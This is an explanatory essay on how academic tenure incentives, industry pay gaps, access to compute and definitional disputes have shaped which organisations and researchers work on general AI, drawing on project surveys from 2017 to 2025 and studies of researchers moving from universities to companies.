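# How organisations and incentives shape who builds general AI

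## General AI and the people who build it

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Engineers build narrow AI, by contrast, for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do almost nothing except play chess. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) recounts that the founders of AI research had general AI in mind, but most of the field later settled for narrow AI.

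A small number of people at a few organisations now do most of the leading work on general AI. Their decisions to take these jobs, and their employers' decisions to hire them, depend partly on pay, access to computers, beliefs about the technology and the prospect of losing their own jobs to it. These decisions may in turn affect what kind of general AI they build, and how soon.

### What counts as general AI

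General AI has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies if it outperforms people at most of the work employers pay for, however much data, electricity and money went into it.

Academic researchers have mostly wanted something else. In 2019, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote this definition in *Pathways to AGI*. They also cite Xu, who in 2024 similarly defined AGI itself as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles.

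Suppose a company trains a model on ten million tax returns until it fills them in better than an accountant. This is progress by OpenAI's definition, but by Wang's it means little until the tax law changes and the model has to cope with rules it has never seen. François Chollet, whom Fletcher and Khan also discuss, made a similar objection in 2019. He argued that a developer can "buy" good performance on a task with enough data, so researchers should measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The choice of definition also matters for staffing, because a developer aiming at the charter's target has a stronger reason to hire for data, engineering and scale than one aiming at Wang's.

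Some company leaders say that general AI is already here, or nearly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has also speculated that some current models are a kind of AGI, pointing to their ability to code as well as Anthropic's top engineers.

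Others dispute all this. Much of the argument concerns ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which remove that memory. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, said the result did not prove AGI because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. ARC-AGI-3 is also closer to Wang's idea of intelligence than to OpenAI's. Evidence about paid work would be more relevant to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, out of the launch. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out this omission. Brockman may be right under some definition of AGI, but the published scores do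 not establish that he is right under Wang's or OpenAI's.

According to Tech Trenches, an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, though independent experts would have had to verify the claim. In April 2026 the companies removed this condition, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

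In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up AGI as a goal and pursue several specific goals instead. They say the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want quite different things, and that OpenAI's definition of AGI reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. This is a reasonable complaint about the science, but the term's vagueness may make it more useful for recruiting people and raising money.

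Frontier labs are organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to keep them from causing harm or escaping human direction. The two overlap. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do damage through a misunderstanding, and also makes it a better product. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called the separation a "false dichotomy" and said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells capable models, but the view may still be right.

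### The employers

At a university, a tenured professor can choose her own questions, publish what she finds and keep her post even if an idea takes twenty years. But she rarely gets a salary near what a company would pay, or much compute, the computing capacity needed to train, test and run models. Her project also depends heavily on her. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found fewer academic projects than in 2017, which they attributed mainly to project leaders leaving, often for other AI work.

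Large technology companies have money, chips and products that can bring a result to millions of people. They can also pay staff in shares that can be sold on the stock exchange. In return, researchers usually give up some choice of topic, since the company has a business to run and may not care about general AI at all. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for general-AI projects at seven big firms, including Amazon and Apple, and found none in 2020, so resources alone evidently do not produce such projects.

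A start-up lab can offer recruits something closer to a cause. General AI may be the firm's whole stated purpose, an early recruit can influence its direction, and her shares could make her rich. But the firm could also fail, and it needs a backer to pay for its compute, which gives that backer a say, or at least an interest, in what the firm does.

State bodies such as national laboratories can offer a steady job and a public purpose, typically on a public pay scale. They have been rare in this field. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 projects, of which only two were wholly inside a government, both in China. Many more received public money through grants to universities and companies.

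Some people and organisations belong to more than one category. Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind when the 2020 survey appeared, and OpenAI counted as both a nonprofit and a private company.

### From a job offer to a research direction

A researcher who has just finished a doctorate might have two offers, one from a university and one from a frontier lab. She compares them on pay, compute, freedom to choose her problems, whether she thinks the work does any good, and how long the job is likely to last, and she decides how much each matters. The lab chooses which applicants to take, which projects to fund, and whom to move when a project ends. Together these choices produce a team with particular skills and a particular amount of compute, and the team will tend to try ideas that suit both. Specialists in training very large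 models, given tens of thousands of chips, will probably train a larger model. How fast they do it depends on how many good people and chips they have and how well the lab manages them.

Incentives that affect who joins a lab do not always affect outcomes. If a lab has ten equally able applicants for every place, one person's refusal changes little. The available machines may also matter more than the team or what it is paid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's 2021 argument that deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, revived in the 2010s largely because of a "hardware lottery", in which the chips on the market happened to be good at parallel processing. Success also helps a lab recruit, because a lab with a successful model can raise money, buy chips and make better offers. Good staff and good results would then occur together whichever came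 first.

Pay at these companies often includes equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. For example, a café owner who cannot afford a manager's full wage might make up the difference with 5% of the café. The manager gets £20,000 if she later sells it for £400,000, but nothing if it closes. Employees usually have to earn promised equity by staying in the job, on a schedule called vesting. If the manager earns a quarter of his stake each year and leaves after two years, he keeps 2.5% of the café and loses the rest. He therefore has a reason to want the café to be worth more and to stay until his whole stake has vested.

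The chain also produces selection effects, which are differences between a group and the wider population caused by who enters or leaves the group. Most people in a gym at six in the morning will probably say they enjoy exercise, but their answers are poor evidence about the rest of the town. A poll of frontier-lab staff on whether anyone should build general AI has the same problem, because many of those who think it's a terrible idea will never have applied to work there.

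### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active general-AI project, not just the technically interesting ones. Baum used only published information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that issued the survey, he went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, mostly in companies and universities.

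Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise between June and September 2020, adding Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers as sources. They treated a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They also raised the 2017 count to 70 after finding 25 more projects that had existed that year. The table gives all three sets of projects as they coded them in 2020. Some projects belong to more than one type or have more than one stated goal, so the columns do not add up to the totals.

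| | 2017, as first surveyed (45 projects) | 2017, corrected (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of organisation** | | | |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Stated goal** | | | |
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
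| Benefit enhanced humans or machines | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Not stated | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The number of private companies more than triples in three years between the first and last columns, mostly because the search improved. Baum had missed small firms, which show up in Crunchbase but do not publish in journals. On the corrected figures, private companies rose from 32 to 39 and universities fell from 21 to 15, a real but modest shift.

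The stated goals need more caution, because they are decent evidence of what organisations tell the public and their recruits but much weaker evidence of why anyone does the work. Companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity (26 of 45) and universities that they wanted to advance knowledge (12 of 15). Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements and acknowledged that profit was probably a more common goal than this. They left out a further 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of doing so, and they suspected that some of these were attracted by the AGI brand.

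The projects also varied widely in size, so counting them makes the field look more evenly spread than it was. Fitzgerald and colleagues put 53 of the 72 projects in their two smallest size classes, which covered those with up to roughly 15 full-time staff. Only four were large, with about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep-learning groups unless they explicitly aimed at general AI, because there were too many to check one by one. They warned that the picture would look substantially different if deep learning could lead to general AI. The claims company leaders now make about general AI concern deep-learning models.

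Since then the leading work has gathered in a handful of companies, whereas half of the largest projects in 2020 were academic. Fletcher and Khan explain today's dominant AI tools by tracing the histories of companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and call the ecosystem in which these tools develop "insular". Anthropic and xAI are not on the 2020 list. Fletcher and Khan chose cases and did not take a census, so their list can't show what share of the field these companies hold, and small projects may well have multiplied too. The concentration is among the leading projects, where training a model takes more compute than a university can normally buy, and many researchers have moved to companies that have it. People who want to work on the most capable models now have only a few employers to choose from.

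## Why university researchers long avoided general AI

From the 1970s until well into the 2010s, most university researchers avoided general AI, and young researchers who named it as their topic could expect trouble finding a job. Researchers avoided it partly because the problem was extremely hard and partly because of how universities decide whom to keep.

### Six years to tenure

At American universities, a new professor typically has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. A committee of senior colleagues then reviews her publications, asks outside experts for letters, and either promotes her or lets her go.

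Anna and Ben are hypothetical researchers of equal ability. After six years, a committee will promote anyone with a major result or at least eight decent papers. Anna spends the whole period on one attempt at a general learning system, which has a 10% chance of producing a major result and otherwise leaves her with almost nothing to publish. Ben starts three small projects a year, such as making a program slightly better at labelling a standard set of photographs, and each has a two-in-three chance of becoming a paper.

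Ben can expect 18 × 2/3 = 12 papers, and his chance of publishing at least eight is about 99%. Anna's chance of tenure is 10%. If a major result is worth as much to the field as 200 small papers, Anna's project is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 small papers on average, compared with Ben's 12. The field would therefore gain from having more researchers work like Anna, even though working like Ben gives each of them a better chance of keeping their job.

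The committee's judgement is reasonable, because several small papers are better evidence of a candidate's ability than one failed big project. Suppose half of all candidates are strong and half weak, and that a weak candidate has a 1% chance of success with Anna's project and a one-in-three chance with each of Ben's. Nearly everyone, strong or weak, would fail at Anna's project, so her failure lowers the committee's estimate of the chance that she is strong only from 50% to 48%. Only about 22% of weak candidates would get eight papers out of Ben's projects, so his success raises the estimate for him to about 82%.

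A university could in principle spread the risk across many researchers. Ten researchers like Anna, working independently, would have a 65% chance of at least one major result. But the university would have to promise them jobs before knowing which of them would succeed, and each researcher has only one career to risk.

Real researchers mix safe and risky projects, so the contrast is usually less stark than this. But general AI was in some ways a worse bet than Anna's project, because nobody had much reason to expect a result within six years and committees had no agreed test for partial success. Tenured professors were freer to take the risk, but they needed grants, and their doctoral students needed papers to get jobs.

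Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a real version of Ben's strategy, called "SOTA-chasing" (for "state of the art"), in which researchers compete for the top score on a popular benchmark, or shared test. The scores are often a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. The group argues that researchers carry on because top scores bring reputation and money.

### After the funding collapses

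Early AI researchers predicted human-level machines within a generation but did not deliver them. In the 1970s, funders in Britain and the United States cut their support and pressed for useful applications. Funding returned in the early 1980s, much of it for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan whose goals included computers that could hold a casual conversation. By the end of the decade, the expert-systems market had collapsed, and the Japanese project never reached those goals.

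Researchers became careful about what they promised. According to a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scholarly society, other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism after several AI "winters". Even many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed how statistical their work was. They also learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

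Some of the older generation disliked this caution. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, published an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", a title that suggests he expected colleagues to dismiss the idea. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that programs could do. This is close to the definition of AGI that OpenAI put in its charter thirteen years later. Nilsson also complained that conservatism had led his colleagues to concentrate on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, instead of machines with human-level intelligence.

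Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was ruder, saying in 2003 that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s and that graduate students were wasting years soldering robots instead of making them smart. Both men had established their reputations before the AI winters and no longer had to satisfy a hiring committee.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) rejects the idea that researchers lacked ambition. He thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field in its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard. He may well be right, but career incentives could still have steered researchers towards other work. Someone can enter the field hoping to build a thinking machine and then spend thirty years on image labelling because that is what gets published.

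### Start-ups and private money

The people who kept working on general AI formed a small community with its own conference, which met in Oxford in 2012. Müller and Bostrom, who hosted it, report in their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016) that the participants were committed to the view that AI research should now return from technical details to general intelligence, and that the vast majority did technical work themselves.

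Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalled in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a researcher on the lunatic fringe. When he and his colleagues started the company in 2010, people at conferences still rolled their eyes at the idea. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had both been researchers at University College London, but they chose to pursue general AI in a start-up.

A company suits this kind of project because an investor, unlike Anna, can back ten unlikely projects and profit from the one that succeeds. A founder who is already rich has even more freedom. In March 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, announced a company that would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Kassan, a computer scientist sceptical of the quest for general AI, attributed the wide newspaper coverage to Hawkins's involvement. Hawkins's fortune and reputation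 from another business gave him roughly the protection that tenure is supposed to give professors.

Some researchers stayed at universities, and Fitzgerald and colleagues' corrected count for 2017 still included 21 university projects. Memories like Legg's are also subject to a selection effect, because journalists seldom interview people who gave up an academic career for general AI and didn't succeed.

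### The case for narrow problems

The cautious majority was arguably right to avoid general AI, because other people can check the answer to a narrow problem. If one team's translation program scores better than another's on the same sentences, rivals can find out why and copy the improvement. But when a general thinking machine doesn't work, it's hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the machine needed another ten years of work.

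Researchers also developed many of the methods that general systems now use by working on narrow problems, which did not require them to believe in general AI. Computer-vision researchers took up neural networks after one won a photograph-labelling contest in 2012. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. AAAI points out that work on formal reasoning also produced the tools engineers use to verify computer hardware.

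However, success on a narrow problem doesn't always carry over to others. Some people had expected computer chess to lead to general intelligence, but it mostly improved computer chess. Academia also nearly missed the most important method, deep learning. Researchers neglected it for decades, partly because of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "gate-keeping" against unpopular ideas, while industry committed itself to expert systems. The committee that turned down Anna would probably have turned down most neural-network researchers too. So academic incentives seem to have been good at improving methods that already worked, but poor at sustaining an unfashionable one long enough to find out whether it would work.

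### How general AI became fashionable

General AI stopped seeming like a separate and slightly eccentric subject once a single model could translate, write code and answer exam questions. According to AAAI, most AI researchers as recently as 2020 would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with statements in plain English, which companies now do routinely.

Researchers' opinions had begun to shift before ChatGPT was released. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), published three months earlier, reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. Narrow majorities regarded recent work on large models as progress towards AGI and thought that AGI should concern their field. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling, which means improving models mainly with more compute, data and parameters,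 could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. Researchers who chose topics based on what they thought their colleagues believed could therefore have followed a trend that most of those colleagues doubted.

By 2024, ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had a workshop on how far away AGI was, which would have been odd for such a conference twenty years earlier. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that 37% of the attending researchers who were polled expected AGI to take more than twenty years, though people who go to a workshop on AGI are not typical of the field.

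Broader surveys show a similar change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2022 the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and that a similar survey a year later brought the date forward to 2047. These dates are not very reliable, because the median moved by more than 69 years when the researchers were asked about the automation of labour instead.

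O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. They found that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Only about 5% of the people they approached completed the survey, and respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant. Even so, a belief that could embarrass an academic in 2005 had become common.

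Business and politics had the same effect. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, firms building very large models constantly claim that AGI is months or weeks away and make this central to their pitch to investors. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, reports that Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at a White House event in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term.

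### The goal lottery

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this is a bad way to choose a goal. They call it a "goal lottery" when incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. Their main example is definitions of AGI based on economic value. They cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profits. A profit target may make sense in a contract, but it's a strange way to define a scientific aim.

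A goal is a lottery winner in this sense only if money or luck has helped it along and there are no good reasons to pursue it. The evidence that money has helped AGI is fairly strong. Companies raise capital on the promise of AGI, and they own the computers that the most ambitious experiments need. Most of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that the technology industry has too much influence on the priorities of AI research.

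The claim that AGI lacks merit is much harder to establish. A goal can be popular for bad reasons and still be good. By 2022, language researchers also had technical reasons to take AGI more seriously, because they had seen single models learn many tasks at once. If Brooks is right, human-level intelligence attracted people to the field long before there was much money in it, so recent investment revived the goal rather than created it.

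One reply is that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind attempted this in 2023 by proposing levels of AGI modelled on those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this approach the strongest alternative to their own view and admit that it might reduce the problems they describe. But they think AGI appeals to people largely because it offers one vision for the whole field, whereas they want many goals and a more even spread of compute among them. They also doubt that a careful definition can rescue such a hyped term.

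In his interview with Hendrix, Blili-Hamelin said he had been surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were. He also made a larger concession, that the scientific failings the paper describes, such as poorly specified goals, exist independently of AGI, although vague talk of AGI makes them worse. If so, dropping the term would help less than the paper's title suggests. Researchers would go on chasing benchmark scores under another name because they would still be rewarded for it.

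The goal lottery argument also applies to the decades when researchers avoided general AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the neglect of deep learning as an example of incentives and fashion misdirecting a field. If hiring committees and nervous funders kept people away from general AI, its unpopularity was no better evidence about its merit than its popularity is now. The argument is a good reason to distrust fashion, whether it favours general AI or opposes it, but it doesn't show which goals are worth having.

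They are more persuasive about benchmarks. They predicted that François Chollet's ARC tests, which were meant to encourage new approaches, would become one more score to chase and attract intense media attention. The argument over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026 suggests that they had a point.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The most quoted evidence of academic doubt comes from AAAI's March 2025 report. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it under Francesca Rossi, then the association's president. AAAI also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research group. Just over half were in North America.

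O'Donovan and colleagues quote two survey results. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". On another question, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritised the direct pursuit of AGI.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* overstated this result by taking it to mean that hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. Someone can think that scaling is a useful part of the route and still doubt that it will be enough. They can also think that AGI is inevitable, as half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did, and that it will take new ideas. However, the question covered all current approaches, so the doubts extended beyond language models.

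The 76% figure is also probably based on well under 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, where AAAI warned of self-selection bias. With so few corporate researchers in the sample, the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside frontier labs. Staff there know the largest models better than most professors do, but they also have a larger financial stake in the answer.

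AAAI has since given the subject more prominence. In December 2025 it began a series of video discussions of the report, starting with AGI. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists the speakers as Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, two of whom work at universities.

The survey's respondents answered well over a year before OpenAI launched Astra and Brockman suggested that it might be AGI. Astra's results make the doubters' position harder to defend but don't refute it, partly because people dispute what counts as AGI and partly because companies have changed both the size of their models and how they train them. The 76% is best read as the opinion of a mostly academic group in about the winter of 2024–25, not as a current forecast.

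## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

Few of the people who answered AAAI's survey worked in corporate research, but most AI researchers in the United States now work outside universities.

One of the first famous departures came in March 2013, when Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had founded with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company was less than a year old and had no product, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) in *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* (roughly, "Beyond the pay gap, to GPUs and data"). Google was in effect buying three people and AlexNet, their neural network, which had won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest. Hinton invited rival bids and stopped the bidding at $44 million. He could have got more, but he and his students had decided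 they wanted to continue their research at Google.

### What scientists will pay to do science

Hinton and his students gave up money for a job they preferred. Economists call this a compensating differential, which is the pay a worker gives up for a job feature she values, or the extra pay she demands for one she dislikes. A nurse might want an extra £3 an hour to work nights, or accept £3 less to work near her child's school. For scientists, the valued feature is usually the freedom to choose their own questions and publish the answers.

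The salary scientists give up for this freedom is hard to measure because the best scientists get better offers of every kind. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $90,000 by a firm that lets its staff publish and $100,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist is offered $60,000 and $70,000 by two similar firms. The strong biologist chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher-paying job. Comparing their salaries would suggest that publishing jobs pay $20,000 more, although each biologist's publishing offer was $10,000 lower.

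The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing offers made to the same person. He used data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. Offers that gave more room for science paid less, even when he looked only at jobs outside universities. The result depended critically on comparing each person's offers with one another.

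Estimates of the wage gap between universities and industry also depend on how researchers measure it. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* reports that the gap shrank from 28% to 13% once the analysis accounted for self-selection and the personal characteristics of the scientists in each sector. More than half of the original gap therefore came from differences in who worked where.

Scientists also differ in how much they value independence, publishing, recognition from peers and basic research. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about these preferences. They examined how well this "taste for science" and other traits predicted whether a student preferred a research career in industry or at a university. A student with little taste for science gives up little by joining a company, so a company can hire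 her more cheaply than an equally able colleague who wants to publish. The staff of the two sectors will then differ in their preferences before any employer influences them.

Career preferences can also change during a doctorate. Roach and Sauermann later surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, once at the start of their studies and again three years later. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports that 80% began with an interest in an academic career and that a third of these had lost it entirely by the time they neared graduation. A shortage of academic jobs does not seem to have been the reason.

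None of this work was specifically about AI, where the amounts of money at stake are now much larger.

### The pay gap in AI

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, have the best data on pay, because they linked publications to the US Census Bureau's employment records. For each author in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic papers, they searched the Census Bureau's files for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. This often produced several candidates, so they looked for the one whom that institution had employed within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of the author–paper pairs.

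The employment records come from state unemployment insurance and cover over 95% of private-sector jobs in the country. Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through their papers, so they could not track those who stopped publishing, as many do when they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues could still observe these researchers' jobs and pay.

One study tracked 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks as well as technology companies such as Google.

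The number of AI researchers at universities grew between about 2000 and 2020, although people often call the move to companies a brain drain. In the matched sample, it roughly tripled, from about 3,800 to 12,000. The number in industry grew about twice as fast, from about 3,500 to 22,500, so companies overtook universities.

The table shows roughly what an AI researcher had to earn to be in the top 1% or the top 10% of each sector, in 2015 dollars.

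| | Industry | Universities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | 2.0 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 | 4.9 |
| Top 10%, 2001 | $236,300 | $183,500 | 1.3 |
| Top 10%, 2021 | $517,300 | $185,700 | 2.8 |

At the top 1% threshold, the pay gap between companies and universities grew from $294,000 a year in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021. If a researcher could reach this threshold in either sector and would give up $500,000 a year to choose her own topics, she would have picked the university in 2001 and the company in 2021, even though she valued that freedom just as much.

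The gap between the sectors also widened for scientists in general, by 75% compared with about 400% for AI researchers. The AI figure is probably too low, because the records count income from vested shares and exercised stock options, but not options that staff still hold or gains on shares they have kept.

However, the top 1% in the two sectors are different people, and a typical professor could not expect to earn five times as much by leaving. Data on researchers who moved give a better estimate of what an individual gains. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left for industry with others who moved between academic jobs, matching them by field, age and year. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who left had risen by 63% relative to the comparison group. The equivalent figure for scientists of all kinds was 23%.

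Before moving, the researchers who left academia earned on average about 37% less than those who moved within it, perhaps because more of them were in junior posts. A relative gain of 63% would therefore bring their pay roughly level with that group's, not 63% above it. Many people who leave may be giving up a postdoc's pay and the hope of a professorship, so the typical leaver is probably not a professor doubling an already comfortable income.

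### Compute as a reason to leave

Stern's biologists had to choose between money and science, but an AI researcher who wants to train very large models may not have to, because the company that pays more also has the computers she needs. A professor is free to study how a model's abilities change as it gets bigger, but this freedom is of little use if the experiment takes ten thousand chips and she has forty. In that case, a strong taste for science becomes a reason to leave the university, and she might even take a pay cut to join a company with enough compute.

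In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues call this "technology-push", as distinct from "researcher-push", in which people leave because they want more money or care less about academic science. They used author affiliations in 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to identify who had left academia. Deep-learning researchers and those whose work had more impact were more likely to leave.

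This is what we would expect if people left for compute, since deep learning uses so much of it. But companies also wanted deep-learning specialists most and presumably offered them more money. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and acknowledged that they could not easily tell the two motives apart. Akcigit and colleagues have salary data but no record of how much compute anyone had before or after moving.

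There is plenty of evidence that universities fell behind in equipment. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning, have pointed out that frontier research needs large teams of researchers and engineers, compute and data together, as Segye Ilbo reports. Universities find this combination hard to assemble. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that universities also produced the first deep-learning frameworks, Theano and Caffe, but Google and Facebook developed the two that later became most popular, TensorFlow and PyTorch. In 2019, Google had 167 papers at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, after dividing credit among co-authors, while Stanford was second with 82.

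Where departing researchers went also fits the compute explanation. Akcigit and colleagues compared large old firms, which had at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, with all other employers. Among university researchers under 40, the share leaving each year for a large old firm rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer. The share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues think large firms benefited because transformers improve with more data and compute, and these firms had both.

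The timing is suggestive, but many other things happened after 2017. Google, for example, turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from its move into the "old" category. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was in the other category throughout. That category's flat 2.6% is not evidence that frontier start-ups had trouble recruiting, because the figure also includes many small firms with no interest in general AI.

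Across all ages, the share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. In 2014 Google DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford University spin-offs, and the three professors among them kept joint posts at Oxford. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher because their records omit most consulting income. A joint post lets a professor use a company's computers while keeping her title and students, but she also owes the company some of her time.

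### Hiring from conference papers

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) shows that the largest technology firms identify good researchers partly by the same signals that universities use.

Researchers matched 150,000 people who had published computer-science papers with their online career profiles. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track jobs three years later, and 5% worked for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%. The shift towards the six firms was at least as sharp among graduates of the top 50 departments as among other graduates, so the firms were not just hiring people whom universities didn't want.

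For doctoral students, each paper published at an AI conference before graduating was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting work at one of the six firms. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. This does not establish that publishing in AI helps students get hired, because a student who already wanted to work at Google would probably choose to write about AI and might have ended up there anyway.

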